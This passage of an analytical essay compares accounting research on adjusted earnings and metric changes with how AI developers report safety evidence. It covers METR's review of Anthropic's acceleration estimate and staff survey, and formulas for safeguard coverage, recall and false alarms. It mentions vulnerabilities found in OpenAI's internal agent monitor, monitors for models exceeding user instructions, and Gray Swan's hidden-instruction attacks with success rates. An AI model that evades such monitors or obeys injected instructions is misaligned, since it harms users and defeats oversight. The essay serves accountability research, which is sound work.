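The data have a weakness because Doyle and colleagues took adjusted earnings from I/B/E/S, a database of analysts' forecasts and company results, rather than from the companies' own announcements. Bhattacharya, Black and colleagues (2003), in *Assessing the Relative Informativeness and Permanence of Pro Forma Earnings*, collected 1,149 press releases from 1998 to 2000 and found that managers' figures differed significantly from the I/B/E/S ones, so they called substituting one for the other problematic. But Doyle and colleagues had checked 50 press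 releases, and 48 prominently featured the I/B/E/S figure. Their main finding probably still holds, though analysts rather than managers may have chosen some of the exclusions they studied.

Their data also end before Regulation G. In the 1990s, a dollar of excluded costs had about 42% of the predictive power of a dollar of adjusted earnings. In Ashby and colleagues' recent data, the proportion is 22% for operating earnings and 11% for cash flow. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different periods and sources, but it suggests that the items companies exclude now are more suitable for exclusion than those they excluded before the rule.

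Since then, however, companies have excluded more recurring costs from their adjusted earnings. Ashby and colleagues found that excluded items were more than twice as persistent in 2013–2023 as in the decade before. The share of managers' adjusted figures that left out some recurring cost rose from 68% in 2003 to 89% in 2023. The typical size of these exclusions rose from 6 cents per share in 2013 to 13 cents in 2023. The largest exclusions used to be mostly irregular items such as lawsuits and repaid debts, but now they include stock-based pay and amortization, which recur every quarter. Disclosing these exclusions in their reconciliations did not stop companies from gradually leaving out more.

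### The test of one-off gains

Excluding a loss makes earnings both more informative and higher, so it is hard to tell which effect a manager wanted. Curtis and colleagues avoided this problem by studying one-off gains, such as the profit from selling a building. A manager who wants to inform investors will report earnings without the gain, even though that figure is lower, while one who wants to make the company look better will leave the gain in.

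Curtis and colleagues found 1,920 quarters between 2004 and 2009 in which companies had one-off gains of at least a penny per share. In about half, the company reported earnings without the gain or stated how much the gain had added per share. In the other half, investors treated the gain as good news when the company announced its results, then partly changed their minds when it filed its full accounts. Evidently too few readers subtracted the gain themselves, although about 90% of all the announcements contained enough detail for a diligent reader to do so.

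The researchers also found 202 cases in which the same company had a one-off loss of similar size within a year of the gain.

| Did the company give earnings without the one-off item? | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Yes, for both the gain and the loss | 37.6% |
| Only for the loss | 27.7% |
| For neither | 25.2% |
| Only for the gain | 9.9% |

Curtis and colleagues reasonably conclude that the most common motive is to inform. But in these figures, about 42% of the companies that adjusted for the loss did not adjust for the gain. A reader who sees a company remove a one-off loss therefore can't be confident that it would have removed a gain.

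Regulation may have made this worse. *The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Following Regulation G* (Baumker, Biggs and colleagues, 2014) found that after Regulation G, 88.5% of managers mentioned a one-off gain in the announcement, but only 34% gave earnings per share without it, down from about 62% before the rule. Perhaps companies decided that a figure that made them look worse wasn't worth the extra paperwork. They were also less likely to remove a gain in quarters when they had no one-off loss to remove.

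### Beating the forecast

AT&T's extra penny fits a wider pattern. *Do Managers Define Non-GAAP Earnings to Meet or Beat Analyst Forecasts?* (Doyle, Jennings and Soliman, 2013) found evidence that managers define adjusted earnings to reach analysts' forecasts. Managers also excluded more costs when it was harder to raise earnings by other means, such as optimistic estimates inside the GAAP accounts, which suggests that they used exclusions as a substitute. Investors partly recognized this and reacted less when a company beat its forecast with the help of exclusions.

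Davidson and colleagues cast some doubt on this. They found that exclusions that lifted a company over its forecast, or turned its loss into a profit, were less persistent than exclusions that did neither. If managers pick exclusions to beat a forecast, those costs should come back more than other excluded costs.

Both findings could be right. A manager who is two cents short may look through the accounts for something to exclude and find a genuine one-off cost. Excluding it is sound, but the manager looked for it only because earnings fell short, and might not have excluded a one-off gain. Over many quarters, this would make the company look better than it is, even if every adjustment was defensible.

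Davidson and colleagues propose a different warning sign. They looked at companies whose GAAP earnings came within a few cents of analysts' GAAP forecast. GAAP earnings are usually a good guide to the future in such quarters, so there is little need for an alternative. When managers published an adjusted figure anyway, the costs they excluded were especially likely to recur. This suggests that a self-defined measure deserves the most suspicion when the standard measure was already working well.

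### Do investors react more to the adjusted figure?

For about twenty years, accounting researchers have believed that investors pay more attention to adjusted earnings than to GAAP earnings. *Do we really know what we think we know* (Christensen, Lewis-Western and colleagues, 2025) argues that this belief comes from misreading the statistics.

Adjusted earnings equal GAAP earnings plus excluded costs, so none of the three can change on its own. For example, if investors expect GAAP earnings of $1.00 per share and adjusted earnings of $1.20, the company can surprise them by 10 cents in three simple ways.

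| | GAAP earnings | Excluded costs | Adjusted earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What investors expect | $1.00 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| Extra income that counts in both figures | $1.10 | $0.20 | $1.30 |
| Extra income that the company leaves out of adjusted earnings | $1.10 | $0.10 | $1.20 |
| Same GAAP earnings, but more excluded costs | $1.00 | $0.30 | $1.30 |

Earlier studies typically fitted an equation like this one:

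share return = *a* + *b* × surprise in adjusted earnings + *c* × surprise in GAAP earnings

They found that *b* was larger than *c* and concluded that investors preferred adjusted earnings. But *b* is the reaction when adjusted earnings rise and GAAP earnings don't, as in the last row of the table, and *c* is the reaction to income that the company left out of its adjusted figure, which investors might sensibly ignore. When extra income raises both figures, the reaction is *b* + *c*. Neither *b* nor *c* alone measures how investors react to GAAP earnings in general.

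Using results from 2003 to 2020, Christensen and colleagues found that investors reacted most strongly to income included in both GAAP earnings and companies' own measures. They call the old conclusion "essentially a misnomer" and think regulators may have less reason to worry that investors ignore GAAP.

That seems a little too optimistic. When Christensen and colleagues examined companies one at a time, *c* was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 81% of them, so there was no clear sign that investors reacted to what those companies had left out. A single company has few quarters to analyse, though, so the test could easily miss a small reaction. Ignoring the exclusions makes sense if managers choose them honestly, but investors who do so risk being misled if managers don't. Investors gave the excluded items noticeably more weight in 2009, 2010, 2016 and 2018. Christensen and colleagues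 suggest that investors trust managers' adjustments less in hard times, when managers may be more tempted to exclude too much.

### Putting the best figure first

A company can influence readers by choosing what to put in the headline, even if it changes no numbers. In an experiment that Brooke Elliott published in 2006, non-professional investors relied more on adjusted earnings when the company emphasised them, and a table reconciling them to GAAP reduced this effect. Professional analysts, however, considered the adjusted figure more reliable when they were given the table, so they relied on it more.

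The SEC prohibits companies from presenting an adjusted figure before the matching GAAP one, but many do so anyway. In *Disclosure Prominence and the Quality of Non-GAAP Earnings*, Chen, Gee and Neilson (2021) examined companies that reported adjusted earnings per share between 2003 and 2016, and found that those that put the adjusted figure first generally had higher-quality adjusted figures. A minority did use prominence to mislead, and their investors tended to monitor them less closely. Prominence is therefore a poor way to identify a misleading figure, although it probably still sways inexperienced readers.

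Christensen, Gomez and colleagues reported in 2021 that when analysts stopped covering a company, its managers became more likely to publish adjusted earnings and more aggressive about what they excluded. Analysts also decide for themselves which adjustments to accept, and managers now seldom publish an adjusted figure that analysts don't also publish. Such cases fell from 13.6% of all adjusted earnings in 2003–2012 to 5.4% in 2013–2023, according to Ashby and colleagues. But analysts' standards may also have slipped, because the costs they agree to exclude now recur more often than they used to. AI safety has no comparably large profession of paid outsiders who recalculate each company's figures every quarter.

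### Changing the definition

A company can make a decline look like growth by changing what it excludes. Suppose its adjusted profit was $100 million last year and would be $97 million this year on the same basis. This year it also excludes legal costs, which were $8 million in both years, and reports $105 million, an apparent increase of 5%. If the company recalculated last year's profit the same way, the figure would be $108 million, and readers would see a fall of about 3%.

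Deloitte's *Consistency of Non-GAAP Measures* explains that, under SEC staff guidance, a measure may be misleading if a company adjusts for an item this year but not for a similar item last year, and doesn't disclose and explain the change.

Companies seem to abuse this freedom less than one might fear. Black and colleagues found that companies seldom change their definitions from year to year, and that when they do, the new version usually gives a better picture of the underlying business. Definitions that differed from the industry norm also usually gave a better picture. These findings describe the average change, so some changes may still have made the picture worse.

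Some definitions are hard to defend from the start. Before the discount website Groupon sold shares to the public in 2011, it promoted a measure called adjusted consolidated segment operating income. Lee and Curatola (2017) explain that the measure left out marketing expenses, much of which Groupon had spent on attracting customers. Signing up customers was the young company's main activity, so the measure excluded much of what it cost to run the business. Groupon dropped the measure before the share sale, after the SEC questioned it.

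A company may also use different versions of the figure for different purposes. *Comparing Non-GAAP EPS in Earnings Announcements and Proxy Statements*, by Black, Black and colleagues, compared the adjusted earnings in companies' results announcements with those in their proxy statements, which explain executive pay to shareholders. Stock market pressure was more closely linked to publishing a figure in the announcement, while contractual incentives, such as pay, were more closely linked to publishing one in the proxy statement. So an outsider can't assume that the figure in a press release is the one a company uses to judge its managers.

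### User counts and other operating metrics

Companies also publish figures that don't come from their accounts, such as numbers of users, subscribers or orders. These operating metrics are the closest business equivalent of safety metrics. They have no GAAP counterpart, so a company can't publish a reconciliation, and readers can't reverse a choice they disagree with in how the figure was calculated. They also usually come from the company's own software logs, as a count of blocked requests would.

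Such metrics can be useful without being better than standard ones. In 2003, Francis, Schipper and Vincent studied industries with their own favourite measures, such as revenue per passenger mile for airlines and sales at existing branches for restaurants. They found no evidence that these measures explained share returns better than earnings did.

Twitter, now called X, shows how hard a change of metric can be to interpret. For years its main figure was monthly active users, which stood at 321 million at the end of 2018, 9 million fewer than a year earlier. In the shareholder letter reporting that fall, Twitter said it would stop publishing the figure after one more quarter. It introduced "monetizable" daily active users instead, meaning people who logged in on a given day through a website or app that could show them ads. Twitter had 126 million of these, 9% more than a year earlier, and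 acknowledged that the new figure was not comparable with those of other companies.

Twitter had a reasonable case for the change, even if the timing invites cynicism. It earned its money from advertisements, so the new figure was closer to what mattered for the business. Twitter also attributed part of the fall in monthly users to its efforts to clean up the platform. If so, the old figure had got worse partly because a safeguard was working. Readers could not tell how much of the fall this explained, and one quarter later they could no longer follow the old figure.

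In April 2022, Twitter disclosed that the new series had been wrong since early 2019 because it counted some people with linked accounts several times. The error was small, at most 1.9 million users a quarter, or less than 1%. But it lasted for three years, and the user figures didn't have to match any other total in Twitter's financial statements. Twitter corrected its figures only as far back as the end of 2020 because it had not kept the older data. An AI company that wanted to recalculate its past safeguard figures after changing a classifier would also need to have kept enough of its old logs.

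Other companies have stopped publishing a metric before it worsened, or without it worsening at all. In November 2018, when iPhone sales were roughly flat, Apple announced that it would no longer publish the number sold. Two months later it cut its revenue forecast, mainly because of weak iPhone sales in China. Netflix's subscriber numbers were growing quickly when it announced in April 2024 that it would stop reporting them every quarter from 2025. An outsider could not have known at the time which of these decisions was a warning of weaker results.

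Investors in Apple, Netflix and Twitter could still use audited figures for revenue and profit, which the companies had to keep publishing even if they stopped reporting their own metrics. If iPhone sales collapsed, iPhone revenue would soon show it. If an AI company stopped publishing its classifier's detection rate, readers would have no such figure to use instead, because no law requires a standard measure of safeguards.

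## Do AI companies frame their own internal figures favourably?

Without a standard measure, outsiders usually can't tell whether a company's published figure matches what its managers saw. METR could check this at Anthropic in 2026 because it read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report.

The figure measured how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, which does not indicate whether its safeguards became stronger or weaker. But the case does show how one company described the same sensitive number publicly and internally.

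### The factor of 2

If AI models help build their successors, AI may improve faster than people can learn to control it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, therefore has an early warning threshold for research speed. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the best rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI doing research rather than an input such as more computing power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

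In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

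The public sentence was accurate and matched Anthropic's best guess. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, and that Anthropic thought the true figure might already be above it. A reader could not have told whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.2. The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind, so falling just below the threshold meant very little. Because the threshold counts what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, an estimate of 1.97 that is still rising arguably meets it.

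In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic's public position changed within three months. In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it amended its securities filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the amended filing contained new text on AI safety. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. In another amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based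 this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its research may have sped up between August and November, so the change doesn't prove that the August statement was wrong.

A rule requiring Anthropic to publish its managers' estimate, along with their doubts about it, would have helped readers a lot in August. A ban on false statements probably would not have helped, because the statement was true.

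### What METR saw and how it measured

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR does not accept payment for such work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

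The main benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's own version of a public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI created the ECI to combine results from many tests into one score. It uses item response theory, which accounts for how hard each test is, so a model can get a score without taking every test. On Epoch AI's public list, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026.

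Anthropic's version, AECI, applies the same method to different tests. According to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, which Anthropic combines with Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the two sets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. AECI can include models Anthropic has not released, but outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

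To detect acceleration, an analyst fits a line with one bend to the scores over time and then divides the two slopes:

acceleration = points gained per year after the bend / points gained per year before it

The result depends heavily on where the bend is. When Anthropic introduced its model Mythos Preview in April 2026, a bend at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 gave slopes of 15.5 and 28.8 points a year, a ratio of about 1.9. A bend at the release of Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, gave a ratio of about 4.3. The result also depends on the earlier slope, since the first ratio would be 1.6 if Anthropic had just had an unusually slow period and its normal rate was 18 points a year.

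METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The table shows how the result of this comparison varied.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
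| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all the evidence it saw | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models, which made a large difference. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Not everyone on the METR team agreed with the overall judgement.

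METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. Other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A faster rise in scores therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is doing more of the research.

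Internal data gave readers a better picture than public data could. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could explain the rise as a single jump at Mythos Preview. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimate to about 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier system card.

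### Four measures of faster research

Anthropic had several other figures for the effect of AI on its work, and they differ widely.

| Measure | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per contributor per day | April to June 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Staff survey on their own output, median answer | March 2026 | 4 times |
| Informal staff polls on the speed of their own work, average answer | October 2026 | About 12 times |
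| Growth rate of AECI scores | Since October 2025, compared with the period before | 1.9 times |

The periods and baselines differ, but the larger reason for the spread is that the figures count different things. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, shows how an eightfold rise in code could go with much less than an eightfold rise in research. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

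increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Developers may also be writing more lines of code for the same task. In a METR trial, those who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, although the estimate was very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the increase in code after adjusting for this is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate of the increase in a researcher's output falls to around 2 times. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

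Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI coding tools do not increase. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which, if computing power stays the same, overall progress speeds up by the increase in researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. If output rises 2.8 times, progress is only about 1.8 times faster, and doubling the pace requires output to rise about 3.5 times. Cotra estimates that it requires a rise of about 10 times, using a different model that allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. So Anthropic was not contradicting its own figure for code when it reported in April that progress was "well short of" an AI-driven doubling.

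Staff reports are the weakest of these measures. Anthropic's staff voted in the October polls by adding emoji to Slack messages, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In an earlier METR study, software developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The choice of average also affects the reported speed-up. In a survey about Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2 times but a mean of more than 3, according to a discussion quoted by LessWrong forum member wunan.

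A company could therefore truthfully tell customers that its engineers produce eight times as much code and regulators that its research has not doubled in speed. Anthropic published both figures, so it did not hide the larger one, but it had a choice only because no rule specified which figure to report. A company could make a similar choice about safeguards, for example by citing a rise in banned accounts in a year when its classifiers caught a smaller share of attacks.

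### The survey of 16 staff

METR had already criticised how Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, used internal evidence. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could work autonomously were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. The result would therefore have looked the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at zero.

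METR thought the wording might also have pushed answers towards low risk. The survey opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out. The table with the main question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Anthropic contacted the five participants who did not choose the lowest answer at first, but not those whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations. When METR published its reviews in May, it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

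A company's conclusion can be correct even when the internal figure supporting it is poor evidence. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because of its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. But METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report alone.

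METR recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and let respondents choose a probability below 1%. It also recommended that Anthropic report measures that change earlier, such as how efficiently its training methods use computing power.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR saw much better evidence in the autumn, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version of its assessment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which are close to what METR had asked Anthropic to report in May.

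Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This concern is reasonable, because a list of what has sped up one company's research would be useful to its competitors, and faster competitors could increase the danger that METR was studying. But the argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which could use it to withhold embarrassing evidence. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it could disagree.

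Anthropic also dropped one planned check partway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to track: that division of computing power, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. Anthropic published its own snapshot of all three and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. The oversight measure is the closest of the three to a safeguard, but it covers agents on Anthropic's own systems, not protections for customers.

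METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Credit for openness

The main argument in Anthropic's defence is that outsiders know about all this because the company let them look. A company determined to look good would probably have published less. METR called the access it received for the autumn study unprecedented. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, praised Anthropic for revealing information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose. The risk report it discusses included the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the report, points out that Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

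METR's other reviews were also fairly favourable about how Anthropic presented its evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

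However, the factor of 2 and the miscounted survey answer both made the risk look smaller than the internal evidence did. Two cases are too few to show a habit, but they are what we would expect when people who believe their company is safe choose among several accurate ways to describe the evidence. They are reason enough to want the underlying figures as well as the company's description of them.

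### Evidence from other developers

Nobody has published a similar comparison for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so Anthropic's record could be better or worse than theirs. Treating Anthropic as the worst offender would penalise it for allowing the comparison.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about monitoring and the pace of progress. xAI did not take part. METR was assessing the risk from AI agents inside the companies, not whether the companies' public statements matched their internal data.

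Another exercise at OpenAI examined a safeguard, the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks there and found vulnerabilities in the system. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. A company in this position could sincerely but wrongly report that its monitoring was working.

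In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also voluntarily published an internal metric, the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not reflect the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code, solve problems and be harmless.

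One company published an internal metric and a competitor replied with the same one, a small example of the convergence O'Reilly hoped for. Both curves fall, but a reader can compare their levels only if the companies measured loss on the same text in the same way. Loss also does not reflect the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so neither curve could show a safeguard weakening.

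### What companies tell investors about AI

A much larger body of evidence comes from corporate filings, where the public has a legal right to important information. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 filings about AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025, and found them to be almost entirely about commercial ventures. Most of these filings, which companies make on a form called the 8-K, announced financial results or agreements such as model licences and contracts for computing power.

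Part of this imbalance comes from the form, which has specific items for major agreements, financial results and, since 2023, serious cybersecurity incidents, but none for AI incidents. Annual reports, which must discuss risks, mention AI more often. Strauss and colleagues cite a finding by the software company Arize AI that 56% of the 500 largest US companies named AI as a risk factor in their latest reports. But they also cite research that found only superficial, boilerplate descriptions of AI risks at companies such as Netflix and Salesforce, and SEC staff repeatedly asked companies for more detail.

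These filings show that a general duty to report what matters to investors produces little specific information about AI risks. The cybersecurity rule named the kind of event that companies had to report, and Strauss and colleagues write that incident disclosures became more timely and comparable after it took effect. The filings do not show how AI developers treat their safety figures, because most of the companies use or sell AI without building the most capable models, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private during the period.

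## What must a report contain to tell a stronger safeguard from a weaker one?

The easiest safeguard figure for a company to produce is the number of harmful attempts it blocked. That number can fall because the safeguard got worse or because fewer people tried to misuse the model, and readers can't tell which from the count alone.

### What a count of blocked attempts hides

Suppose people have *N* exchanges with a company's models in one quarter. Prevalence, *p*, is the share of those exchanges that are attempts at misuse, so there are *N*·*p* attempts. If the safeguard has coverage *c* and recall *r*, *N*·*p*·*c* of these attempts meet it, and it catches a share *r* of them. Therefore

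blocked attempts = *N*·*p*·*c*·*r*

missed attempts = *N*·*p* − *N*·*p*·*c*·*r* = *N*·*p*·(1 − *c*·*r*)

Suppose a company has one million exchanges in a quarter, of which 0.1% are attempts at misuse. Its safeguard covers every exchange and catches 90% of the attempts, so it blocks 900 and misses 100. The next quarter there are again one million exchanges, but the company reports only 540 blocked attempts. The table shows three possible reasons for the drop.

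| | Attempts | Blocked | Missed | Share of attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Next quarter, if misuse fell to 0.06% of exchanges | 600 | 540 | 60 | 90% |
| Next quarter, if coverage fell to 60% | 1,000 | 540 | 460 | 54% |
| Next quarter, if recall on live attacks fell to 54% | 1,000 | 540 | 460 | 54% |

The published count is the same in all three cases, but the number of missed attempts is either 60 or 460. A steady count can be just as misleading. If misuse rose to 0.15% of exchanges while recall fell to 60%, the company would still block 900 attempts, but it would miss 600.

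The share of attempts stopped is coverage times recall, *c*·*r*. It doesn't depend on prevalence, so it is the best single figure for whether protection is getting stronger. Companies should still publish coverage and recall separately, because a company can fix a gap in coverage by switching the safeguard on, whereas poor recall may require a new classifier. Readers also need *N* and *p* to work out how many attempts got through, which doubles if misuse doubles, even when the safeguard is as good as before.

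The formula assumes that misuse is equally common in covered and uncovered traffic, but attackers have an incentive to look for the uncovered part. Suppose a safeguard covers 90% of traffic and blocks 90% of the misuse attempts there. If half of 1,000 attempts go through uncovered traffic, it blocks 450 and misses 550, whereas the formula would predict 810 blocked and 190 missed. A company therefore has to look for misuse in its uncovered traffic too.

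Coverage can also be partial. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, and that can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor to one of the interfaces businesses use to access the model. On another interface, the monitor can send an alert about some requests but can't automatically pause the conversation, because nothing links one request to the next. A useful coverage figure would separate the traffic the monitor can block, the traffic where it can only send alerts, and the traffic it doesn't cover, and give the share of each, since an alert that arrives after the harm is less useful than a block.

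Recall depends on whether the company counts attempts or attackers. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tries 15 times has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15) of getting through at least once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, hid malicious instructions in material that OpenAI's models would read while doing a task. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. Because people who fail may try again, a stronger safeguard can also produce more blocked attempts from the same number of attackers.

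### What an outside test could detect

Suppose an outside tester sends the same 1,000 attacks through the company's chat app every quarter, and the safeguard blocks 900 of them in the first quarter. If recall on live attacks later falls because the company loosened its classifier, the safeguard should also block fewer of the test attacks. If recall falls only because attackers found new methods, the safeguard should still block about 900.

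| What happened | Result of the fixed outside test | What the company's own data could show |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse fell | Still 90% | Fewer harmful attempts in a reviewed sample of traffic |
| The safeguard stopped running on some products | Still 90%, unless the tester also uses those products | A gap between all traffic and the traffic the safeguard checked |
| The company loosened its classifier | Lower | Lower recall in a reviewed sample |
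| Attackers found new methods | Still 90%, because the test contains only old attacks | Lower recall, if reviewers recognise the new attacks |

When misuse falls but the safeguard stays the same, the test correctly shows no change. It also detects a loosened classifier if some of the test's attacks are close enough to the threshold to get past it. But it would miss the other two problems. A tester can reduce the gap in coverage by testing every public product, but usually can't test products that only staff or contractors can use.

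The company's data can reveal all three problems, but can't easily distinguish a loosened classifier from cleverer attackers, since recall falls either way. If live recall falls but the test score doesn't, attackers have probably changed their methods. If both fall, the safeguard has probably weakened.

### False alarms

A safeguard that blocks every request has perfect recall, so a report must also give the share of harmless exchanges that the safeguard blocks. If that share is *f*, the number of harmless exchanges blocked is *N*·(1 − *p*)·*c*·*f*. In the first quarter of the example, if *f* were only 0.1%, the safeguard would block 999 harmless exchanges as well as the 900 harmful ones.

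The two rates together can help show whether a safeguard has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or has only become more cautious. The GPT-6 Astra system card contains two pairs of biology results. One pair comes from BioTIER, SecureBio's test of a model with safeguards switched on. The other comes from OpenAI's own test, which covers only the model's refusal training.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
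|---|---|---|
| BioTIER: requests the model should refuse, refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| BioTIER: harmless requests refused | 1% | 4.7% |
| OpenAI's test: severe requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI's test: harmless requests refused | 1.1% | 2.2% |

In both tests, GPT-6 Astra stopped more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study decisions of this kind, offers a way to separate skill from caution. Imagine that a safeguard gives each request a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests and more harmless ones. A better safeguard instead moves the scores of the two groups further apart. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the groups is

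*d* = *z*(recall) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For BioTIER, *d* is about 2.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's higher refusal rate could therefore come entirely from greater caution. For OpenAI's test, *d* rises from about 3.9 to 4.9, which suggests a real improvement.

These calculations are rough because real scores may not follow bell curves, the 1% is a rounded figure, and the two tests used different requests and different safeguards. More caution may also be the right choice when the subject is dangerous biology. But someone who saw only the rise from 66.2% to 82.9% would probably have concluded that OpenAI's safeguard had become more discerning, and the BioTIER results don't support that conclusion.

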